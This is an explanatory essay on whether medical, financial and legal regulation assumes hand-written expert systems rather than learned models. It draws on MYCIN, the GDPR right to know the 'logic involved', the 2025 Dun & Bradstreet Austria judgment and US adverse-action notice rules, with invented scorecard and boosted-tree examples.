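# Rule-based assumptions in the regulation of learned AI systems: medicine, finance and transport

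## Expert systems, ordinary software and learned models

An expert system is a program that reasons with explicit if-then rules, which its builders write from what human experts tell them. A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters fitted to data; nobody writes a rule for each decision. Hospitals, banks and carmakers now use learned models, but much of the regulation governing them seems to assume a hand-written program. It may require a stated logic, a documented path from each requirement to the code, a specification fixed before use, or the same output whenever the input is the same. Some of these demands look as though their drafters had expert systems in mind. Others may come from ordinary software engineering, or from the statistical scoring formulas that psychologists were already studying in the 1950s.

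Distinguishing expert systems from ordinary software and learned models requires a fairly exact idea of what an expert system did. MYCIN is a convenient example because its builders published so much about it. A group at Stanford University developed it in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. It began with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978, according to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*.

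### One rule and its explanations

A typical MYCIN rule has conditions, a conclusion and a number. Scott, Clancey and colleagues use Rule 009 as an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Under this rule, if the organism is gram-negative (one of two large groups into which a staining test sorts bacteria) and a coccus (round), there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*, a genus that includes a common cause of meningitis. The 0.8 is the rule's certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that expresses how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the conditions are definitely true.

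MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it gathers the rules whose conclusions concern identity and tries them in turn. Each condition in a rule becomes a smaller goal, for which the program searches for further rules or prompts the physician for an answer. It calculates the certainty of each conclusion by simple arithmetic, which *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from the project, discusses in detail. Suppose that the stain is certain (1.0) and the physician is only fairly sure of the shape (0.7). MYCIN takes the lower figure, 0.7, and multiplies it by the rule's strength, 0.8, to get 0.56. If a second rule supports *Neisseria* with strength 0.5, the program combines the two positive values X and Y as X + Y(1 − X), which gives 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.78. It generally treats a condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less as not known, and does not apply a rule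 that depends on it.

A physician can interrupt the program with two commands, WHY and HOW. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues print, question 15 asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program displays the rule it is trying and separates the conditions already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen) from the one still open. The display shows that a "no" would point to the family Enterobacteriaceae with strength 0.8. A second WHY moves up a level, to the rule that needs the family to find the organism's identity. HOW moves down a level, to show how a condition was established. The program cites Rule 027 for the oxygen condition, and for the stain it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

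These responses come from the history tree, where the program records every goal, the rules it tried for that goal and why any of them failed. The explanation therefore consists of the steps that produced the advice. The program can put any rule into English because its developers wrote every rule using a set of about 60 building blocks, each with its own template.

### The same decision with fitted weights

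Now imagine a small learned classifier for the same question. It has two inputs: g is 1 if the organism is gram-negative and 0 if not, and c is 1 if it is round and 0 if not. The classifier computes a probability of *Neisseria* as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(−4 + 2.5g + 3c))

For a gram-negative coccus, the sum in the inner bracket is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. For a gram-negative rod, the probability is about 0.18. The 0.82 is close to the 0.8 in Rule 009, but it comes from numbers that no physician asserted. A fitting procedure chose −4, 2.5 and 3 (invented numbers here) because they best matched past cases in which the laboratory had eventually identified the organism. Records from another hospital would give different numbers.

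At this size the classifier is readable, arguably more so than MYCIN. Shortliffe points out that anyone can rewrite a conditional probability as a rule of the form "if the evidence is true, conclude the hypothesis with probability X." A computer can also fit a decision tree to data and print it directly as if-then rules. The difference becomes serious in larger models. A neural network that takes in a microscope image may multiply its pixels by millions of weights, and although a computer can store every multiplication, none of them is a step that a physician could accept or dispute. Developers then often turn to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterward, such as a list of the parts of the image that most affected the score. This explanation may not be accurate, whereas MYCIN's printout showed the actual steps.

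### Four assumptions

The comparison brings out four things that a regulation may take for granted about a machine:

- The rules are explicit. A person can read the conditions on which each output depends, as statements about the subject matter.
- The reasoning can be traced. For any single output, someone can recover the steps that led to it, in terms that a knowledgeable person can check.
- The specification is complete before building. Before anyone builds the system, a written statement lays down what it must do for each kind of input.
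- The same input gives the same output.

How many of these assumptions fail depends on the kind of learned model. A locked model's parameters do not change after release. A continually learning model keeps adjusting its parameters as new cases arrive. A sampling model computes probabilities for possible outputs and picks one at random according to those probabilities, as chatbots usually do when choosing each next word. A model can both learn continually and sample.

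| Assumption | Locked model | What continual learning changes | What sampling changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | Fails, except for small formulas and trees | Nothing | Nothing |
| Traceable reasoning | Fails for reasons, though anyone with the model can repeat the calculation | Repeating it takes a saved copy of each version | Repeating it takes the random draw as well |
| Complete specification | Fails: the data settle the response to each input | Tests before release describe an earlier version | Tests have to cover a spread of outputs |
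| Same input, same output | Holds | Fails over time | Fails from one run to the next |

So the first three assumptions already fail for most locked models, and those failures should not be blamed on learning after release. A locked model can still be repeatable, however. Once locked, the classifier above gives a gram-negative coccus the same 0.82 today and next year, apart from rounding differences between computers. If it kept learning, the figure might be 0.74 by June. If it drew a diagnosis at random with those probabilities, two runs a second apart could disagree although no weight had changed. An operator can usually prevent this by fixing the random numbers or always taking the most probable output.

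An auditor still gains something from a locked model. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares what an investigator could reconstruct from several kinds of decision system. Rule engines rank highest, with five of six kinds of record available by construction, and classical machine learning ranks much lower. The ranking comes from applying the paper's own scheme in theory, not from auditing working systems. The scheme's distinction between replaying a decision and judging it is more useful. A log of the inputs, model version and processing steps allows a replay, but it may not be enough to judge whether the right data were available or the model was fit for the purpose. Solozobov limits the assessment of machine learning to fixed versions, because continual learning and random processing steps make even replay less reliable.

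### What MYCIN's rules left out

Expert systems were less open than this suggests. The MYCIN group later tried to turn the program into GUIDON, a tutor for medical students, reasonably expecting that students could learn from rules supplied by experts. But the rules explained surprisingly little. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey attributed this to things that the rule authors had never written down.

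The rule about alcoholic patients follows a diagnostic plan that no rule states. It has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Only the last is evidence about the organism. The age condition comes before it so that the program will not ask about a child's drinking. The first three carry the plan, which moves from the general to the particular, by making the program settle whether there is meningitis before it asks what type. WHY could display the next rule up, but that did not explain to a student why the program considered meningitis before bacteria. Where several rules bore on the same goal, the program tried them in numerical order, so one question often came before another because somebody had entered its rule earlier.

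The rules also did not contain their own justification. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight but does not give the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and discolours the permanent teeth. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for example when the infection may kill the child and discoloured teeth are the lesser harm. Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly that they were plainly not reporting steps they had taken. Ten years later, Clancey went further in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), arguing that being a "glass box" is not a property of a program, because whether people can see through a design depends on how it relates to the practices of the community that uses it.

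The certainty factors were also less transparent than they looked, because many combined a probability with a judgement about how serious a mistake would be. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that the rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* partly because that organism is so often fatal and resists common antibiotics. Such a factor cannot be read as a frequency. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact values mattered by changing them and running the program, as a tester of a learned model might do now. They rounded every certainty factor to a coarser scale and repeated ten meningitis cases. When the scale had steps of a third, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases and the treatment in one. When it allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. The treatment advice was robust, partly because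 one drug covers many organisms, but nobody could have established that by reading the rules one at a time.

Explicit rules gave no protection either against distribution shift, a difference between the data or conditions for which people built and tested a model and those it encounters in use. Clancey describes a case in which *Coccidioides* meningitis appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not been to the San Joaquin Valley, where patients normally caught it, because unusual winds had carried the organism to them. MYCIN's rules could not diagnose such cases, but a human expert could by thinking about how the disease travels. A locked model has the same weakness, and its repeatability does not help, because it keeps giving the same answer after circumstances have changed.

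### Judged by its prescriptions

The main published evidence that MYCIN gave good advice came from a test of its prescriptions, not its rules. An earlier study had been hard to interpret because the specialists knew they were judging a computer and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded comparison, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a senior fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries of the cases. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

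Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the disease, then rated each of the 100 prescriptions as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the raters did not know that one prescriber was a program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or better (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of raters (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
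|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, but it led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, too few to rank one above the other. The results suggest that it prescribed about as well as good specialists on these cases. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are few, and they leave open whether practising physicians would accept the program and whether patients would do better with it.

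Tests of performance can also mislead when the cases are too easy. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a study for NASA, describes R1, an expert system that worked out how to assemble orders for VAX computers. Its owners put it into routine use after five rounds of testing, each on the ten most recent orders, many of which were trivial. A year later, a human expert was still reviewing its output and changing 40% to 50% of the configurations.

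Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026), in *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, describe an antibiotic adviser designed to meet all four assumptions. Experts write its logic in advance, every output traces to a rule, identical inputs give identical outputs, and the system makes no recommendation when information is missing or contradictory. The evaluation runs the system on invented cases and counts how often it follows its specification. It deliberately does not measure whether the recommended drugs work, as Gárate and colleagues acknowledge. This narrow test may suit a hospital that wants its written policy followed exactly, but a program could score perfectly and still enforce a bad policy, which is the kind of error the raters in the 1979 study could catch.

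### Three possible origins

A regulation's assumption of explicit rules or a complete specification may have come from conventional software engineering rather than expert systems. Software engineers had their own reasons for requiring documents. In the scheme Rushby describes, developers begin with a specification, and each later phase produces a document against which the next can be checked. Verification checks that each level, down to the code, implements everything in the level above it and nothing else. Validation checks that the finished program meets the user's original requirements. Verification depends on traceability, the documented links in both directions between each requirement, the code that meets it and the test that checks it. MYCIN's history tree differed in that it traced one piece of advice to the rules behind it. Military procurement standards already governed this kind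 of development in the 1980s, and aircraft software standards belong to the same tradition.

Expert systems fitted that scheme badly. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe "exploratory programming", a style suited to small knowledge bases, in which the specification grows alongside the program. Rushby wrote of specifications for AI software that "generally there aren't any". Rushby also warned that very similar inputs could produce wildly different outputs, because a small change might send the search through the rules down another path. Such a program may still give identical outputs for identical inputs, so repeatability does not guarantee stability. Culbert, Riley and Savely (1987), in *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems*, blamed the way people developed expert systems rather than the technology, and held that, with properly documented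 requirements, verifying one might be easier than verifying conventional code. Both sides agreed that the usual practice fell short. A legal demand for a complete prior specification therefore more likely comes from ordinary software engineering than from expert systems as people built them.

Rushby also proposed a partial remedy that carries over to learned models. When nobody can specify the best output, developers can specify the worst tolerable one. For example, one expert system planned how to load army equipment onto aircraft. Its developers could hardly define an ideal loading plan, but they could require that the aircraft stay in balance at every stage of unloading in flight, and a second program could check whether a plan met that requirement.

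Statistical scoring is older than both expert systems and today's neural networks. A score adds up a few weighted factors, and people judge it by how well it predicts. Rushby reports a comparison by the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan on forecasting students' grades at the University of Oregon. The experts' forecasts had an average validity (the correlation between forecast and result) of 0.37. A formula that weighted every factor equally reached 0.60, and one fitted to the actual grades reached 0.69. A regulation based on this tradition would tend to require an account of which factors counted most and how accurate the score has proved, as supervisors of bank models do. This requirement can look like a demand for an expert system's reasons, since people can also read a short list of weighted factors.

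The three traditions overlap so much that only documents can show where a particular demand came from. The text of the regulation may name the kind of program it was written for, or a preamble, committee report or reply to consultation may show what the drafters had in mind. Dates can rule out a source, since a provision older than expert systems cannot derive from them. Without such evidence, one can report only a resemblance. Proving where a demand came from does not show whether it is a good one. A person who is refused a loan may be owed reasons just as much when a bank clerk makes the decision as when the bank uses a neural network.

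## The European right to know the "logic" of an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed personal data in the European Union since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. The word "logic" applies easily to MYCIN, which could print its rules and the steps it had taken. For a learned model, it could mean the training procedure, the fitted weights or the factors that mattered for one person, or it could refer to nothing that anyone could usefully state. The phrase is older than the GDPR, and several of the people involved in drafting it wrote down what kinds of machine worried them.

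### From "reasoning" to "logic"

The European right to know the logic of an automated decision began with the French law of January 1978 on data files and civil liberties. The law followed a scandal over SAFARI, a government project to link the state's records on each citizen through a single identifier. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 and then the GDPR adopted the law's two main ideas about automated decisions.

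| Text | The right to know | The limit on the decision itself |
|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 | "to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing" (Article 3, translated) | Courts may not rest a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and nobody else may do so on such a profile alone (Article 2) |
| Data Protection Directive, 1995 | "knowledge of the logic involved in any automatic processing of data concerning him" (Article 12) | A right not to be subject to significant decisions that rest solely on an automated evaluation of the person, with exceptions (Article 15) |
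| GDPR, 2016 | "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Articles 13, 14 and 15) | A similar right, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent (Article 22) |

During the negotiations on the Directive, the European Parliament proposed a right to challenge "the information and arguments used in the automatic processing", which is nearly a translation of the French Article 3. The final Directive used "logic" instead. When France revised its law in 2004 to implement the Directive, it also replaced "reasoning" with "logic". The GDPR covers the right to contest separately, in Article 22(3), which requires a company that relies on a contract or on consent to let the person reach a human, give their point of view and contest the decision.

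### What the drafters had in view

According to *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020), the French legislators were reacting to "crime coefficients" in the United States. The name suggests numerical scores, which belong to the statistical tradition. Expert systems were still laboratory projects in 1977, when Jacques Thyraud wrote the Senate report that discusses the coefficients. Thyraud was mostly worried about the future. He conceded that human decisions are fallible, but warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where a decision involves interpreting the law.

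In 1992, explaining an amended draft of the Directive, the European Commission wrote that the results of "more and more sophisticated software, and even expert systems" look so objective that a human decision-maker may give them too much weight. The word "even" marks expert systems as especially advanced software, and the Commission did not suggest that their reasoning was easy to follow. It was also defending the limit on automated decisions, not the right to know the logic. The passage shows that the drafters knew about expert systems, but it is weak evidence that they chose the words "logic involved" with those systems in mind.

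There is more direct evidence for a related, non-binding text. In 2010 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a recommendation on profiling that also offered people the logic behind a profile. In the Council of Europe's *Profiling and Convention 108+* (2020), the computer scientist Benoît Frenay and the lawyer Yves Poullet wrote that the recommendation was drafted with early profiling systems in mind. These were "based on traditional expert systems" and had limited capacities and a fairly transparent logic, whereas later AI systems often work "in an opaque fashion". Such plain statements of a drafter's assumption are rare, and Poullet was well placed to know, having co-written a study of profiling for the same Council of Europe committee in 2008.

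Their remark still needs some caution. It came ten years after the event, and it is the opinion of two authors rather than Council of Europe policy. It also fits poorly with the recommendation's preamble, which refers to software for calculation, comparison and statistical correlation. Most importantly, a recommendation from 2010 cannot be the source of a phrase in a Directive from 1995. The remark is good evidence of how specialists had come to picture "logic" by 2010, but the French material is better evidence of the right's origin, and it points towards scoring.

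### The dispute over a right to explanation

Soon after the EU adopted the GDPR, Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017) that it would in effect give people a right to have a decision explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. Their examples of the general kind of explanation included a requirements specification, decision trees and predefined models, so they too described "logic" partly in terms of a program written in advance.

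Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR required companies to give only the general account. Articles 13 and 14 require the information when a company obtains the data, usually before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 lets people request the information later but uses the same words, and "envisaged consequences" also refers to the future. Only recital 71, in the preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision reached, and recitals are not binding.

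The drafting history gives this last point some support. Djeffal quotes a draft in which the Parliament put "an explanation of the decision reached after such an assessment" into the operative text, and the final compromise left the phrase in the preamble. In the Parliament's draft, however, a human made the assessment, so the phrase may originally have described what the reviewer owed the person rather than what anyone could extract from the machine.

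Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps the person who receives it, at least enough to use their other GDPR rights. They also doubted that an account of the system and an account of a decision were separate. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, a full enough account of the system, combined with the person's data, also accounts for the decision. This works in principle for a locked model, but a full account of a large model may be far too long for anyone to use.

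Other critics asked whether individual explanations were the right remedy. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), worried that such a right leaves policing algorithms to people with little time or expertise. Djeffal gives the example of software that selects tax returns for fraud checks. Explaining its selections would help people evade the checks, so independent oversight might protect taxpayers better.

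Part of the difficulty is that people want explanations for several purposes, as Selbst and Barocas argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). Some think that respect for a person requires giving reasons, whatever the person does with them. Others want to know what they could change to get a better result next time. An explanation may also let someone judge whether the decision had a defensible basis. A statement can serve one purpose but not another. For example, "your income is below €2,000" tells an applicant what to change but does not show that the threshold is sensible. Even a perfect description of a learned pattern may not show why the pattern should affect the decision, so Selbst and Barocas wanted developers to document the choices they made in building a model.

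### When a score counts as a decision

The right to know the logic applies only if there is an automated decision. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, argued that it merely calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. It took this position after a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, and it declined to disclose its method of calculation. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected the argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), an Advocate General's advisory opinion in a later case, explains that under this ruling, producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract.

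Without this ruling, the agency would have owed no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The test is how much a lender relies on an output, regardless of the program's design, so a set of expert rules, a points table or a neural network could all produce a decision in this sense.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

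The later case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit automatically, and the phone company acted on the result. CK asked for the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, the opposite of the phone company's conclusion. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, and CK went back to court.

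The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK check these, the expert also wanted the company to supply other people's results, including at least 25 comparable cases. The list fits a scorecard, a table that assigns points to each age band or address type and combines them by formula. It would not suit an expert system or a large learned model, so it is based on a statistical picture of the system.

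In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that Article 15 gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The Court's main reason was that people cannot effectively contest a decision whose reasons they do not understand. This is close to the reading of Selbst and Powles, and it largely settles the dispute against Wachter and colleagues, at least for requests that follow a decision. (Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to explanation for certain high-risk systems.)

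The Court read "logic" broadly. It compared the language versions of the GDPR and noted that the Czech and Polish texts use words meaning "procedure" and "principles". In its view, the term can cover "a wide range of 'logics'", and the judgment does not limit it to rules that someone wrote.

Dun & Bradstreet would not satisfy the duty merely by handing over a complex formula, an algorithm or "the detailed description of all the steps", because none of these is concise and intelligible. Excluding the detailed description is awkward for the view that the law was written with expert systems in mind. MYCIN was best at producing a complete trace of its rules and goals, and a long trace would presumably fail the Court's test. But the Court did not accept complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used. The Court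 of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", words that are missing from the English text of the judgment at that point.

The Court then suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Vienna court remains free to ask for something else.

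Richard de la Tour's opinion would have required the company to describe its criteria and their weighting, and would have let the person verify a "causal link" between the method and the result. The judgment does not repeat this requirement. It requires the explanation to match what the company actually did, and it requires Dun & Bradstreet to account for the difference between the "equal weighting" result and the one the phone company acted on. But a customer may have no way to detect a false explanation. CK could see the mismatch only because the disclosed score contradicted the refusal.

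The Court's answer on trade secrets makes some checking possible. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would reveal a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Richard de la Tour expected such conflicts to be uncommon because companies do not have to hand over the algorithm itself.

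### What a lender using boosted trees could truthfully say

The Court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the result to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed these for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). Let x be the person's actual data, x′ an altered version, f the model and y′ the desired output. The method looks for the x′ that minimises

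λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises altered data that do not produce the desired output, and a large λ makes that penalty dominate. The second, d, measures how far the altered data are from the real ones, so the search favours small changes. The formula does not depend on how f works inside, so anyone who can submit altered data and see the new result can look for a counterfactual.

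Boosted trees, a common kind of learned model for credit data, are a good test of the Court's reading. The training program fits a small decision tree to past loans, measures the remaining errors, fits another tree to reduce them and repeats this, often for hundreds of trees. The score is the sum of their outputs. A person can read each tree but would struggle to follow how several hundred of them together produce a score.

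An invented lender uses only three trees and accepts an applicant if the total is at least zero. The income tree gives −0.4 to people who earn less than €2,000 a month and +0.3 to everyone else. The address tree gives −0.3 to people who have lived at their address for under 12 months and +0.4 to everyone else. The combined tree gives −0.2 to people who earn at least €2,400 a month and have been at their address for under 12 months, and +0.1 to everyone else. The applicant earns €1,800 a month and moved in eight months ago.

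| Data | Income tree | Address tree | Combined tree | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,800, 8 months (actual) | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.6 | Refuse |
| €2,000, 8 months | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 | Accept |
| €1,800, 12 months | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | Accept |
| €2,400, 8 months | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Refuse |

The lender could truthfully say that it used the applicant's income and time at the address, that a program fitted to past loans combined them, and that an income of €2,000 would have led to acceptance if nothing else had changed. A supervisor with a saved copy of the locked model could confirm the last statement in seconds. But it would be false to tell the applicant that people need an income of at least €2,000. With an income of €2,400 and the same eight months at the address, the model's output is still a refusal, perhaps because a few such borrowers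 happened to default in the past. Developers who anticipate this particular oddity can prevent it by requiring that the score never fall as income rises.

The lender could not fully complete the Vienna expert's list either. It could state one value for incomes below €2,000 and another for incomes from €2,000 to just under €2,400. From €2,400 upwards, the effect of income depends on the time at the address, so income has no fixed weight. The lender could report an average weight across all its customers, as EU guidelines on automated decisions suggest, but the average may fit this applicant poorly. Feature attribution methods divide one person's score among the inputs, but using them also involves choices.

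Counterfactuals also require choices. Twelve months at the address would have secured the loan too, so the lender has two true answers. To compare such changes, Wachter and colleagues proposed dividing each one by the typical spread of that factor in the data. If the spreads are €500 and 20 months, an extra €200 counts as 0.4 and an extra four months as 0.2, so the lender would mention the address, which needs the smaller change. If the spread for time at the address is 8 months, the four months count as 0.5 and the lender would mention income. The applicant then gets a different reason from the same model. A lender that wanted to avoid mentioning an embarrassing factor could probably find a true counterfactual that left it out.

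Of the purposes that Selbst and Barocas describe, the counterfactual best serves that of telling people what to change, though it does not guarantee a future result. If the lender retrains the model next month, an income of €2,000 may no longer be enough. CK could not have changed her date of birth, but learning that a different age or sex would have reversed the result might have helped her contest it. The counterfactual cannot show that the lender was right to rely on the pattern. That would require evidence about how the lender built the model and how often its predictions proved correct.

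The Court's reading therefore removes most of the rule-based assumptions from "logic". A lender that uses boosted trees can describe its procedure and give true counterfactuals without having any written rules. The "principles" are harder to explain, because almost all the lender can truthfully say is that past borrowers with similar data repaid less often, which is also all that a lender using a traditional scorecard could say. A lender could instead fit a small, clear set of rules that imitates the model and present those rules as the reason, but they would not be the principles "actually applied" if they did not match what the model did for that applicant.

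### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that would rewrite Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The rewrite concerns when a company may leave a decision to a machine. The duty to explain the logic is in Articles 13 to 15, but those articles refer to Article 22 to identify the decisions they cover.

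Member states negotiate their common position in the Council of the EU. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council compromise that appeared to drop the restructuring. The next draft, which the Council explains in its note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), also kept the prohibition but would make it easier to use the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. Under the draft, a decision could be necessary even if a human could have taken it. An applicant would then find it harder to argue that a bank with loan officers does not need to let a machine decide alone.

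The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot begin until the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have tabled many amendments, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of them on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking* of individual members' approaches to the package.

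## Reasons for refusing credit in United States law

In 1976, Congress gave applicants refused credit the right to know why, two years before France passed the law that led to the European right to know the "logic" of an automated decision. Under the American law, which does not mention logic, a lender must state why it refused a particular applicant, whether a loan officer, a points table or a neural network made the decision.

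### The duty to give specific reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in lending. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, according to the appeal judgment in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (Justia). Under the U.S. Code, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender takes "adverse action", it must either send its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening one customer's terms and declining to raise a credit limit. A statement of reasons must contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken" (OpenJurist).

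Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Federal Reserve wrote it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now administers the version that applies to most lenders. A lender must give its principal reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, it cannot simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low, as a passage quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action* shows.

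Even a reason that sounds specific may convey very little. General Motors' lending arm refused Fischl credit, telling him that "credit references are insufficient". Fischl argued that the real grounds were a short credit history and a loan too large for someone with his existing debts. In 1983 the appeals court agreed that the notice was inadequate.

In a circular on notices, the CFPB (2024) described two purposes of the duty to explain refusals. The duty makes discrimination harder to hide, and the explanation lets applicants correct mistakes or improve their chances next time.

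### Scoring systems and judgmental systems

Regulation B recognises two ways of assessing borrowers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically, based on key attributes". To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the system must meet four conditions:

- its data come from comparing creditworthy and noncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period
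- its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests
- its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it
- the lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions weaken.

Any other system is "judgmental". The distinction matters mainly because it determines how a lender may use an applicant's age. A qualifying system may use age as a predictor if it does not count old age against anyone, while a judgmental system may consider age only in narrower ways. BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* explains that the definition has no other purpose, and that a lender may legally use an automated system that does not meet it.

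An expert system for loans would not qualify as empirically derived if its builders took the rules from experienced loan officers rather than from a comparison of good and bad borrowers. It would count as judgmental. But the official commentary on judgmental systems refers to factors reviewed by "the person making the decision", and no person makes the decision in an expert system. The drafters apparently had not considered this kind of program. A neural network could qualify as empirically derived if the lender fitted it to repayment records and kept validating it. None of the four conditions for qualifying requires that anyone be able to interpret the model.

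Credit scoring was "a relatively young science" in the mid-1970s, when the drafters were working out how to regulate it, according to a history of the definition on BankersOnline. MYCIN, an expert system, was then still a university project. Together with the text, this timing is unusually good evidence that the drafters wrote the rule for statistical scorecards rather than expert systems.

### One scorecard, two sets of reasons

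Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that accurately describe factors the system actually scored. It may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with repayment is obscure, such as the commentary's example of "age of automobile". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. There is no fixed number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help.

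To find the principal reasons, a lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of other applicants. The commentary describes two possible comparison groups, which are all applicants and those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender then gives as reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

Suppose an invented scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 200. The applicant scores 160.

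| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall | Average among all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 66 | 6 | 85 | 25 |
| Card balances | 35 | 55 | 20 | 62 | 27 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 42 | 22 | 38 | 18 |
| Time in job | 45 | 40 | none (5 above) | 42 | none (3 above) |
| Total | 160 | 203 | 43 | 227 | 67 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name length of residence and card balances under the first method, but card balances and payment record under the second. The applicant's payment record is only slightly worse than those of the people who just passed, who tend to have mediocre payment records offset by long residence. Both notices would comply. If the lender listed every factor with a shortfall, the two methods would produce the same three reasons in a different order.

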